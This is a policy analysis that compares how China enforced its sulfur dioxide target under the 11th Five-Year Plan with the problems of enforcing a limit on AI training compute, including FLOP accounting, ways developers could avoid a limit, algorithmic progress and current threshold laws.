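# China's sulfur dioxide enforcement under the 11th Five-Year Plan as a precedent for limits on AI training compute

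## Two plans with the same sulfur target, and the idea of a compute limit

Sulfur dioxide (SO2) is a polluting gas that comes mainly from burning coal. China's government twice promised to cut the country's SO2 emissions by 10% in five years, first in the 10th Five-Year Plan (2001–2005) and again in the 11th (2006–2010). Emissions rose by more than a quarter under the first plan, then fell by about a seventh under the second, after the government began to enforce the target seriously.

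Some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Whoever enforced such a limit would have to do what China had to do for sulfur: decide what to count, hold someone responsible for it, measure it, look for anything unreported and penalize those who exceed the limit.

### Sulfur and the Chinese state

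High concentrations of SO2 cause breathing problems, and long exposure can cause respiratory illness and aggravate heart disease. In the air, the gas also forms sulfate particles and acid rain, which damages forests, crops and buildings in China and reaches Japan and Korea. Cao, Garbaccio and Ho (2009), in *China's 11th Five-Year Plan and the Environment*, trace the emissions to heavy coal use with little pollution control. Coal supplied 72% of China's energy in 2005 and fuelled about 79% of its electricity. In 2006, industry, including mines and utilities, emitted 86% of the reported SO2, and power generation alone emitted 47%. A power plant can remove the gas from its exhaust with a scrubber, but scrubbers are expensive to run as well as to build, so an operator who has one still saves money by switching it off.

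China's five-year plans set out its leaders' goals for the economy and society. China took the practice from the Soviet Union in the 1950s and kept it after turning to markets. The Communist Party's leadership shapes the goals, and the National People's Congress, the national legislature, ratifies them. Xu (2021), in *Environmental Policy and Air Pollution in China*, describes the plans as a system of many layers. The national plan of 2006 sat above a plan for environmental protection, which sat above a plan for acid rain and SO2, and every level of government had its own plan. The 11th Plan was the first to sort its goals into two types. The government expects the market to deliver "expected" targets, while central agencies and local governments must ensure that "binding" ones are met. Cao and colleagues count 14 of the plan's 22 main indicators as expected and eight as binding, and the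 cut in major pollutants was among the binding ones.

China has four main levels of government: the center in Beijing, the provinces, the cities and the counties. The center makes national policy and supervises the provinces, which adapt that policy and supervise the cities. Cities and counties do most of the work of applying it. For the 11th Plan, the center bargained with the provinces over how much each would cut its sulfur dioxide emissions. The targets ranged from 25.9% for Shanghai to zero for Tibet, Hainan and three others.

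Each level of government has its own environmental officials, but a local environmental bureau answers mainly to the government of its own province, city or county. That government controls the bureau's budget and, since a reform in 1999, has had the larger say in choosing its head. Beijing has firmer control over local governments through the party, which at each level picks the leaders of the level below. These leaders are cadres, a term for party and state officials that includes the heads of state-owned companies. Under the cadre evaluation system, superiors grade, promote and punish cadres based on set targets.

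### The same target twice

| | 10th Plan (2001–2005) | 11th Plan (2006–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the SO2 target | Not binding | Binding |
| Emissions in the base year | 19.95 million tons (2000) | 25.49 million tons (2005) |
| Goal for the final year | 18.0 million tons | 22.95 million tons |
| Official result | 25.49 million tons | About 21.85 million tons |
| Change | +27.8% | −14.29% |

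The figures for the 10th Plan come from the State Council's *National Eleventh Five-year Plan for Environmental Protection* (2008), in which China's cabinet admitted that the country had missed its environmental targets. Emissions in 2005 were about 42% above the target. For the 11th Plan, the State Council's *National "12th Five-Year Plan" for Environmental Protection* (2011) reported a fall of 14.29% from 2005, which is the basis for the 2010 tonnage in the table. Stoerk, who used NASA satellite data instead of Chinese statistics, found a fall of 11%.

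The State Environmental Protection Administration, which became a ministry in 2008, had not asked for a second attempt at a 10% cut. As early as 2002, one of its deputy heads admitted that the first target would be hard to reach. A midterm review completed in 2004 dropped the cut but still projected that emissions in 2005 would match those of 2000. In December 2004 the agency therefore proposed that the 11th Plan only hold emissions flat. The party's top leaders then took over the drafting, in a team under Premier Wen Jiabao, and in October 2005 they called for a reduction in total emissions. Xu reports that the 10% cut reappeared in a draft the following month. Emissions rose 13.1% in 2005 alone, so the new goal for 2010 allowed far more SO2 than China had emitted in 2000. The goal was still demanding because the economy was growing fast, and any cut had to more than offset the emissions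 from burning more coal.

### Why the first attempt failed

Sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 3.4% over the first two years of the 10th Plan, 2001 and 2002, and then rose by 32.3% in the remaining three. The most direct reason for the rise was coal. Power stations almost doubled the amount they burned between 2001 and 2006, according to Cao and colleagues, as they tried to keep up with demand and relieve shortages. In 2005 only 12% of China's thermal generating units had scrubbers to clean their exhaust.

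Emissions rose because coal use surged, and officials' incentives help explain why local governments allowed it. Jin, Andersson and Zhang (2016), in *Air Pollution Control Policies in China*, describe an evaluation system that nominally covered most public business but in practice depended on economic growth and a short list of "veto" targets, such as birth control, which an official had to meet to have any chance of promotion. Pollution counted toward neither. Wang (2013), in *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy*, likewise finds that officials who missed environmental targets before 2006 faced few consequences.

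Shen (2022), in *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, looked for evidence of these incentives in city-level data. In cities with high reduction targets, enforcement under the 10th Plan grew laxer the longer a leader had been in office, which fits the idea that leaders put growth and stability first as they built up their records. The evidence for those years is rather thin. Shen's main measure, the share of SO2 that industry removed before it reached the air, comes from official yearbooks and starts only in 2003.

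The environmental bureaus responsible for meeting the target lacked the money and staff to monitor polluters. A bureau that pressed a large local employer too hard also threatened a source of growth for the leaders who set its budget. The national agency was also weak. It had held ministerial rank since 1998, but it was not a full ministry, and its head could attend State Council meetings only by invitation. The State Council listed poor enforcement and "little punishment to lawbreakers" among the problems that remained in 2005.

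Polluting was also cheaper than cleaning up. In 2005 the fee for emitting SO2 was 0.63 yuan per kilogram. Estimates of the cost of avoiding a kilogram of emissions differ widely. Jin and colleagues give 4 to 6 yuan for coal-fired power plants, while Shen gives an average of about 1.2 yuan. Even at the lower figure, a plant saved roughly half the cost by paying the fee instead. In some places companies paid willingly and did not abate, and the bureaus used the money to cover their own running costs. The maximum fine for breaking the air pollution law was 500,000 yuan, about $60,000 at the time, usually a small fraction of what a company had invested in its plant.

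Xu suggests the change of leadership as another possible cause. Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao took over the party leadership in November 2002 and the government in March 2003, more than two years into a plan that their predecessors had written. Emissions began to rise steeply almost immediately. Economic growth had increased only modestly, from 8.7% to 10.2% a year, so it does not explain the steep rise on its own. Xu allows that the timing may be a coincidence, and the coal boom of the same years makes that quite plausible. Still, the same leaders wrote and carried out the 11th Plan, so it did not have this problem.

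The 11th Plan kept the 10% target but changed many of the policies around it. The target became binding, and the party made meeting it a condition of promotion for local leaders. From 2007, Beijing's own inspectors checked the cuts that provinces reported, with help from six regional supervision centers. Regulators narrowed their list of priority pollutants to SO2 and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water. The government shut down small, inefficient power plants and had larger ones fitted with scrubbers. It doubled the emission fee to 1.26 yuan per kilogram in 2007 and kept a price premium, dating from 2004, for electricity from plants that ran their scrubbers. Local authorities also took on more staff, and the number of environmental inspectors grew by nearly 20% between 2005 and 2008, to 59,477. *Sulfur dioxide control in China* (Schreifels, Fu and Wilson, 2012)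 compares the two plans and credits the later success to a combination of such measures rather than to any one of them.

Many scholars had predicted that China could not close the gap between its environmental rules and their implementation without fundamental institutional reform. That reform did not happen, as environmental law stayed weak and the division of power between the central and local governments stayed largely the same. Xu began studying the subject around 2007, assuming that policy failure and the lack of democracy were behind the pollution, but later had to rethink that explanation.

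### Training compute and limits on it

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows fractions. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) put the training compute of the most advanced language models at close to 10^27 FLOP. They estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses about the same amount in a year to answer some 2.5 billion prompts a day. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and it does not count toward training compute.

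Lawmakers can attach two different rules to such a number. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as a duty to report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents it as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A compute limit is an amount that a developer may not exceed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with both, in which companies would have to register any training run above 10^25 FLOP and could not exceed 10^27 FLOP.

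Enforcing a compute limit on each model differs from enforcing the sulfur target because the limit fails as soon as a single developer breaks it. China capped total national emissions, so one cheating power plant made little difference to the result.

Supporters of limits point out that models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more compute. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control systems far more capable than today's, and that a ceiling on compute would give researchers time to learn how. They also consider compute easier to police than ideas or data, because large-scale training takes many specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists "compute caps" as a possible enforcement tool, though it also devotes a section to the risks of governing AI through compute. Opponents say that a limit would hold back useful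 research and favor countries that ignored it, and that enforcing it would let governments see too much of private computing. Some doubt that FLOP are the right measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls on advanced chips, matched leading models at a fraction of their training cost, according to Bornstein and Bedi. If methods keep improving like this, a fixed limit will allow more capable models every year.

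No published work appears to have compared China's sulfur plans with limits on training compute. Bornstein and Bedi come nearest, applying cap-and-trade to AI. In this system, borrowed from pollution control, a government issues a fixed total of allowances that companies may trade. Their cap is on inference rather than training, and is meant to reward efficiency, cut emissions and help smaller companies and universities compete. It also relies mainly on a market. China used fees and price premiums against sulfur too, but most studies of the 11th Plan treat the threat to officials' careers as central, and no trading scheme contains such a threat.

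## How far emissions fell under the 11th Plan, and what caused the fall

Officials whose careers depended on the result supplied much of the data behind the officially reported 14.29% fall in emissions. Interviewees told Wang that the best way to falsify such data is to report good but believable results, and Wang remarks that the final figures fit that description. Satellite measurements, which Chinese officials could not influence, suggest that the targets did reduce pollution, mostly from 2008 onward, but leave the size of the national fall uncertain.

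### Strict and lenient provinces compared

The most direct test comes from *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China* (2018), by the economist Thomas Stoerk, which used readings from the Ozone Monitoring Instrument, in orbit on NASA's Aura satellite since 2004. The instrument measures sunlight scattered back from the Earth, which scientists use to calculate the amount of SO2 in the air below, in Dobson units. SO2 stays in the air for only 4 to 36 hours, so a high reading points to a nearby source. Ground stations could not have provided this check, because SO2 readings from those years exist for only a few large cities, according to *Air Pollution and Under-5 Child Mortality* (2024), which uses the same satellite data.

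Beijing had set the provinces very different targets. Stoerk reasoned that if the targets worked, SO2 should have fallen more in provinces with strict targets than in provinces with lenient ones, and only after the plan began. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In simplified form, Stoerk's equation is:

SO2 in a province in a given year = β × (the province's target, if the plan has begun) + province effect + year effect + error

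The province effect controls for lasting differences between provinces, such as one having more heavy industry, and the year effect controls for changes that affected the whole country at once. β is the extra change in SO2 associated with each additional percentage point of target. Stoerk estimated it with official emissions for 2002–2010 and again with satellite readings for 2005–2010.

Stoerk found that a target 6.7 percentage points (one standard deviation) stricter was associated with 5.8% lower emissions in the official data. In the satellite data the figure was 10.5%, but the readings were too noisy to rule out an effect of zero. When Stoerk looked only at the areas around polluted cities, where the signal is stronger, the effect was 10.9% and barely statistically significant.

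This estimate measures a difference between provinces, but it is the source of the 11% that people often quote as an independent estimate of China's national fall. Stoerk's abstract can be read that way, and a summary on the London School of Economics website says that China cut its emissions by 11%. If one province had to cut by 15% and another by about 8%, the estimate means that SO2 around the first province's polluted cities fell by about 11% more, or rose by that much less. The year effect removes any change the two provinces had in common, so the method cannot show how far emissions fell nationally, and the 11% should not be treated as a second measurement of the official 14.29% fall.

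Stoerk also estimated the effect separately for each year of the plan:

| Year | Official emissions (thousand tons) | Satellite SO2 around polluted cities (Dobson units) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | +0.94 | 0.00 |
| 2007 | −2.27 | +0.01 |
| 2008 | −6.40 | −0.01* |
| 2009 | −9.67* | −0.02* |
| 2010 | −11.41* | −0.03* |

*Each figure is the change that goes with one extra percentage point of target. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant at the 5% level.*

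For 2007, the official figures suggest compliance, but the satellite readings suggest the opposite. This is consistent with fieldwork cited by Stoerk, which found that misreporting was common in the plan's first two years. But neither estimate for 2007 differs significantly from zero, so the disagreement is only weak evidence of false reporting. From 2008, both sources show an effect in the same direction, and it grows each year.

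Stoerk counted words about air pollution in provincial governments' annual work reports to see what provinces did in the meantime. Once the plan began, provinces with targets one standard deviation stricter used such words about 31% more often, mainly because they mentioned sulfur more. Claims about work already done were most common in the 2007 reports, which reviewed the previous year, when the satellite data show no effect of the targets. Stoerk ran the same count for "forest" and "medical care", which relate to other goals of the 11th Plan, and found no link with the sulfur targets. Stoerk concludes that provinces complied at first in their rhetoric and only later in reality.

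That conclusion may be a little harsh. Stoerk also cites evidence that power companies began to act at once, and that the share of capacity with scrubbers soon rose from under 10% to over 20%. Some provinces that talked about sulfur in 2007 were probably building equipment that had not yet reduced emissions.

Stoerk attributes the turn in 2008 to monitoring, because that year Beijing took control of emissions reporting from the provinces and major polluters had to have automatic monitors. The timing also fits other explanations. Scrubbers ordered at the start of the plan would have entered service at about the same time, and the government had doubled the emission fee in 2007.

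Stoerk also tested whether more inspectors meant better results and found no support for the idea. He divided 123 prefectures (the city level of government) into four groups by the number of enforcement officials per square kilometer in their province. From 2008, a stricter target had almost no effect in the group with the fewest officials. It was associated with reductions of 6.4% and 8.4% in the two middle groups, and with an increase of 7.6% in the group with the most. The staffing data covered only 44% of China's enforcement officials, so the test is rather crude.

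The method has other weaknesses. The satellite data include only one year from before the plan, 2005, so they give very little evidence that strict and lenient provinces had been following similar trends. The official data go back to 2002 and do show similar trends, but Stoerk distrusts them. Krotkov, McLinden and colleagues (2016), in *Aura OMI observations of regional SO2 and NO2 pollution changes*, put the total error of a single satellite reading over a polluted area at 70–150%. Averaging over a year reduces the random part to 10–15% but leaves systematic errors, which matter less for Stoerk's purpose if they stay the same from year to year.

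A more serious problem is how Beijing chose the targets. Stoerk assumes that Beijing did not base them on how it expected each province to develop, and finds no sign that it did. The targets were not significantly related to the cost of cutting emissions, for instance. But a senior government researcher told Wang that poorer provinces received lenient targets to give them more room to develop, and therefore to pollute. If so, SO2 would have risen faster in those provinces even without targets, and Stoerk's comparison overstates their effect.

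Satellite data give weaker support for the national total. Shen reports that official emissions and satellite readings closely tracked each other between 2005 and 2010. Over parts of northern China with many large new power plants, SO2 rose from 2005 to 2007 and then dropped sharply in 2008. But over the North China Plain as a whole, which has the world's worst SO2 pollution, Krotkov and colleagues report a downward trend only from 2011. A national fall of about the official size is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

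### Enforcement over a leader's term

Shen studied prefecture leaders rather than pollution. Under the 10th Plan, enforcement had grown laxer over a leader's term, and Shen tested whether the binding target stopped this. Of the 252 prefectures in the data, 237 received a binding target. The other 15 were too few and too different to serve as a comparison group, so Shen compared prefectures with their own past.

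Shen's main analysis includes only leaders whose whole term fell within one plan, in prefectures that had to cut emissions by at least 15%. This left 238 yearly observations from 32 prefectures. Shen measured enforcement by the removal ratio, the share of its SO2 that industry removes. The ratio fell by 0.28 with each additional year a leader spent in office under the 10th Plan, but by only 0.05 under the 11th. Shen concludes that leaders enforced the rules more steadily once their promotion depended on the result.

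The direction of this finding is more believable than its size. The average ratio in these prefectures was only 0.36, so an actual fall of 0.28 a year would have eliminated most sulfur removal within two years. Shen's estimate excludes changes that affected all prefectures in the same year, and the data for the 10th Plan are limited. Shen also found no significant effect across all prefectures with binding targets.

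Scrubbers might explain the result without any change in how leaders behaved over their terms. A plant that installed one in 2007 and continued to run it would have kept the local removal ratio up, whether the mayor was in the first year of a term or the fifth.

Shen tried to support the official data with satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide (NO2). Burning coal produces both NO2 and SO2, but scrubbers are designed to remove SO2, so the ratio of NO2 to SO2 should rise when they are running. Under the 11th Plan this ratio showed no significant trend over leaders' terms, as one would expect if enforcement was steady. But the values ranged from −88 to 383 around a median of about 1, so a large trend could easily have gone unnoticed. The satellite also launched too late to cover most of the 10th Plan.

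### Scrubbers, closures and day-to-day regulation

The physical changes that reduced emissions are easier to identify than the policies that caused those changes. Two sources give rough estimates of how much each measure contributed. Cao and colleagues describe a joint study by American and Chinese researchers that forecast, before the results were in, how much SO2 each of the two main measures would avoid. After the plan ended, Wang asked officials how much of their reductions had come from each kind of measure.

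| Measure | Change between 2005 and 2010 | Forecast cut in SO2 | Share of cuts, according to Wang's interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution-control equipment, mainly scrubbers | From about 10% to 86% of coal power capacity | 5.4 million tons, from fitting 167 gigawatts | 60–80% |
| Closing outdated plants | About 70 gigawatts of small power plants closed | 2.1 million tons, from closing 50 gigawatts | 20–30% |
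| Stricter day-to-day regulation | No comparable figure | No forecast | Very little |

In the forecast, scrubbers account for 72% of the combined cut and closures for 28%, which is close to what the interviewees said. The forecast cuts add up to 7.5 million tons, about twice the fall in the official total, because coal use was growing. Each gigawatt of small plants closed was expected to avoid about 42,000 tons of SO2, against 32,000 for each gigawatt fitted with scrubbers. China had about 115 gigawatts of small thermal plants in 2006 and closed the equivalent of three-fifths of them.

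The interviewees' shares are approximate. They come from a few places and cover water pollution as well as SO2, so "equipment" includes sewage treatment plants. They also reflect what inspectors credited, mostly installing equipment and closing plants.

The low share for regulation is easy to misread because the category covered tighter standards, more frequent enforcement and better operation of existing equipment, but not the pressure that made companies buy scrubbers. An environmental director at a state-owned power company told Wang that before the 11th Plan the company had installed no scrubbers and thought its only duty was to pay the emission fee. Under the plan it received a target for scrubber capacity, and its leaders were personally responsible for meeting it. In this case at least, the pressure produced a large investment that an inspector could see. It was harder for inspectors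 to tell whether companies then kept their scrubbers switched on.

Stoerk compared provinces and found that those with stricter targets closed more small plants, except Beijing and Shanghai, which had probably closed theirs already. But provinces with stricter targets did not install significantly more scrubbers, or install them earlier. The closure figures come from a January 2008 planning document, so they may include some plants that never closed. Even so, the pattern suggests that provincial targets affected closures, while a national factor drove the installation of scrubbers, which accounted for most of the cut in emissions.

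That national cause may still have been the enforcement system. Every provincial leader with a target had reason to fear missing it, and the central government published schedules for installing scrubbers at specific plants. But the way scrubbers spread is also consistent with power companies everywhere responding to the same prices and subsidies.

### Other explanations for the fall

The global slump of 2008–09 came just as the targets began to show an effect. Less industrial activity means less coal burned, so emissions might have fallen without enforcement. Comparing SO2 with NO2 helps test this, because a slump would reduce both gases while scrubbers would mainly reduce SO2. In 2008, NO2 hardly changed over the parts of northern China where SO2 dropped sharply, which suggests that the power plants were producing about as much electricity as before. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China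 has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (de Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) found that NO2 rose from 2005 until about 2011 in most of the polluted areas it covered. Growing traffic accounts for some of that rise, so the test is imperfect, but a slump cannot explain why SO2 fell while NO2 did not.

The slump could still distort Stoerk's comparison. It hit exporters hard, and China's export industries are concentrated on the coast, where Stoerk finds that Beijing demanded larger cuts. Some of the extra improvement in provinces with strict targets may therefore have come from lost export orders rather than from the targets.

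Scrubbers may also have become cheaper. In 2005, removing a ton of SO2 with a scrubber at a Chinese power plant cost between $84 and $916, depending on the coal. Stoerk thinks innovation, mass production and cheap local inputs may have lowered the cost during the plan. If so, cutting emissions was more affordable for companies under the 11th Plan than under the 10th. But the lower cost would partly be a result of the plan, since it created much of the demand that let manufacturers mass-produce scrubbers.

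The price premium paid to plants with working scrubbers is another possible cause. It applied across the country, which would explain why scrubbers spread regardless of provincial targets. Companies need time to order and build scrubbers, so the fact that few plants had them at the end of 2005, after the premium began in 2004, is only weak evidence against this explanation. No study described here separates the effect of the premium from that of the orders to install scrubbers.

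Cleaner coal made some difference, but the size of the effect is unknown. Stoerk cites an estimate that the sulfur content of coal burned in power plants fell by about 20% in 2005, before the plan began. Emissions still rose that year because plants burned much more coal. Stoerk could not test the effect of coal quality during the plan because no reliable data exist on the sulfur content of coal by province and year.

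Part of the fall in emissions may also have been temporary. In 2010, some local governments about to miss their energy-efficiency targets cut off electricity to factories, and in places to homes, hospitals and traffic lights. According to Wang, this also helped them with the sulfur target, because it idled coal-fired power plants. Thousands of businesses turned to diesel generators, which generally pollute more than large power plants and did not appear in the official SO2 statistics. It is unknown how much this lowered the 2010 figure.

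None of these explanations accounts for the whole change, and the slump looks the weakest. Separating the effects of the different parts of the enforcement system is harder. Schreifels and colleagues credit six factors: the choice of policy instruments, political accountability, verification of emissions, political support, fewer targets, and political and financial incentives. China changed nearly all of them nationwide within about three years. Researchers can estimate the effect of stricter targets, at least roughly, because strictness varied by province. But no group of provinces had career penalties without central verification, or verification without subsidies, so nobody can estimate what each would have done alone.

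This narrows what a government could learn from China about enforcing a compute limit. The evidence reasonably supports the package as a whole, but gives much less support to the popular view that the threat to officials' careers was the decisive part. A government that copied only that part would be going beyond the evidence.

### Sulfur and other pollutants after 2010

SO2 fell much faster after the plan ended. Krotkov and colleagues report a drop of about 50% over the North China Plain in 2012–2015, which they attribute to an economic slowdown and government limits on power plants and industry. Fondriest's *Sulfur Dioxide*, a news article about later satellite research by Li and coworkers, reports a 75% fall across China since 2007. Under some projections, levels would not have fallen this low until 2030. Most of the improvement therefore came after 2010, when China had also tightened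 its emission standards. The later fall shows that the gains of the 11th Plan lasted, but the policies of 2006–2010 were not its only cause.

Unlike sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides (the group of gases that includes NO2) had no target in the 11th Plan, and their emissions kept rising. The 12th Plan (2011–2015) called for a 10% cut. De Foy and colleagues found that NO2 levels peaked in about 2011 and fell strongly through 2015, and they conclude that China probably exceeded its goal. Economic change may have contributed here too, but this is a second case in which a pollutant began to fall only after officials were held accountable for it.

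Fine particles (PM2.5) and ground-level ozone also got worse while SO2 was falling, according to Jin and colleagues. Both are more harmful to public health than SO2. They form largely through reactions among other pollutants, including SO2, nitrogen oxides and vapors from vehicles and industry, so cutting SO2 alone was not enough to reduce them. China did not treat PM2.5 as a major pollutant until 2012, and officials told Wang that environmental problems outside the targets got little attention. Jin and colleagues cite estimates that PM2.5 and ozone caused roughly 1 to 1.2 million deaths a year in China from 1990 to 2015.

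## Deciding what a limit counts

Chinese officials worked to reduce the pollutants that Beijing chose to count, and the effect of a limit on AI training will likewise depend on what it counts. A ton of SO2 was the same amount of pollution in 2010 as in 2006, but developers learn over time to train more capable models with the same number of FLOP.

### Tons and FLOP compared

Training compute is only a proxy for the danger of the finished model, unlike SO2, which is itself harmful once it leaves the chimney.

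| Test | Sulfur dioxide | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Do amounts add up across sources? | Yes | Only within one model |
| Does a unit do the same harm whoever produces it? | Roughly, though location matters | No |
| Can the harm occur without the unit? | No, though other pollutants do similar damage | Yes |
| Can outsiders estimate it? | Yes, from the coal a plant burns | Yes, but often only roughly |

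Because tons of sulfur dioxide add up, Beijing could set a national total and divide it among the provinces, and a deep cut in one place made up for a small one elsewhere. Total FLOP across AI developers is a poor guide to how capable their models are. If a thousand companies each train a model with 10^23 FLOP, they use 10^26 FLOP in total, but none of their models comes close to what one company could train with 10^26 FLOP in a single run. A compute limit therefore has to apply to each model, and the authority has to decide where one model's training ends and another's begins.

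Because SO2 is short-lived, a ton emitted upwind of a large city does more damage than a ton emitted in a desert, but China's national target counted them equally. The differences are larger with compute. One developer may use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that predicts the weather, while another uses the same amount to train one that finds security holes in software. A limit on training compute would count both the same, though only the second model would worry a regulator.

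Compute's biggest weakness as the quantity to limit is that the harm can occur without much of it. A power plant cannot cause sulfur pollution without emitting sulfur, but a developer can obtain a capable model without a large training run, and in a growing number of ways.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

An outsider can start from the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives:

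training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The other way is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed of each × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that a developer achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, and each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Together, the chips would do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

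An inspector could use each method to check the other. The same chips could train the trillion-parameter model in about 35 days. If a developer declared that model but had kept the chips busy for all 100 days, the inspector could ask what the other 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP had been used for.

The formula based on parameters assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models do not. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10^24, close to the figure of 3 × 10^24 in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An outsider who knew the total number of parameters but not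 the number active for each token would overestimate the model's training compute eighteenfold.

The formula also works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Making an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may discard most of them. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to process very long texts and to write training data with another model. The hardware method counts all of this, but it also counts failed runs and any unrelated work on the same chips.

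Even the definition of an operation can be disputed. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that an operation on 8-bit numbers should count as half of one on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which removes the benefit of choosing one format over another.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no standard method for counting training compute. They think the details matter little, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year, which soon exceeds any difference between methods. That is reasonable for a threshold that triggers a report. But a limit would give developers reason to train right up to the permitted amount, and a factor of two in the counting could then decide whether a run was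 legal.

### What a limit on each run misses

The simplest limit would cover only pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Heim and Koessler recommend that thresholds count only this stage. They note that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that many different companies may fine-tune the same model. But they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

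Heim and Koessler made their recommendation in 2024, before most developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning. A limit that excluded this stage would now encourage developers to move more work into it. The total described in a recital to the European Union's AI Act is broader and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Scher and colleagues likewise count any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning.

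Neither definition covers computation used after training ends. A model often gives better answers if its operator lets it work on a problem for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a developer could use this to bring a model trained below a threshold up to the level of models above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Researchers can increase how much a model can use well, but it takes time. Counting the computation used to run a model would be awkward, because the total would depend on what each user did with it.

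Developers can also get around a limit by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability for far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the main reasons developers may be able to stay below thresholds. Distillation alone is unlikely to produce a model far more capable than the larger one, so it matters most where powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

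A developer could also divide a run into parts. It might stop just below the limit and call the rest of the training a new run, or have several companies train pieces and combine them. Each reported number would then be smaller, but the finished model would be much the same. A power plant can't reduce the sulfur it emits by dividing its coal between two boilers. The obvious remedy is to count all the compute used to train a model, including any earlier model it was built on, but the authority would then need a record of which earlier models each model was built on.

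### How quickly a fixed limit loses its meaning

Developers keep finding better methods and data, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the fall at a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study. Many authors use a factor of about 3, from 2024 work by Ho and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements after pre-training contribute a further factor of 3, which would bring the total to 9.

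If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed limit allows as much capability as a limit r^t times higher would have allowed at the start. The limit therefore in effect loosens by a factor of k after ln k / ln r years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the limit has loosened tenfold | Loosening after five years |
|---|---|---|
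| 2 times | 3.3 years | 32 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 243 times |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | About 7,800 times |
| 9 times | 1.0 years | About 59,000 times |

At the middle estimate of 3 times a year, a compute limit left fixed for five years, the length of one of China's plans, would be like a sulfur target under which each ton did 243 times as much harm by the end as at the start. On most of these estimates, a fixed limit would restrict roughly what it was meant to for a year or two at most.

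Estimates of how much AI models improve without using more compute are shaky. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common scale of capability and finds that these gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With a sixteenfold spread, nobody could set a reliable timetable in advance for tightening a limit.

A limit on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more as models get bigger. If that is right, some of what looks like steady progress came from the growth in compute, and a limit that stopped this growth would stay effective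 for longer than the table suggests.

On the other hand, algorithmic progress could speed up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such advance could arrive with little warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that developers may automate research on algorithms relatively early, which would speed up that research.

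A regulator could respond by lowering the limit. If training efficiency tripled every year, the regulator would have to cut the permitted compute by two-thirds annually to hold capabilities steady, and would soon have to police much smaller operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those. China never faced this problem with sulfur, because no new technique let a small boiler emit as much as a large power station.

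### Thresholds in current law

The three best-known laws that refer to training compute all use it as a threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish information about the model and report serious incidents; the largest companies also publish a safety framework | None |
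| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | None |

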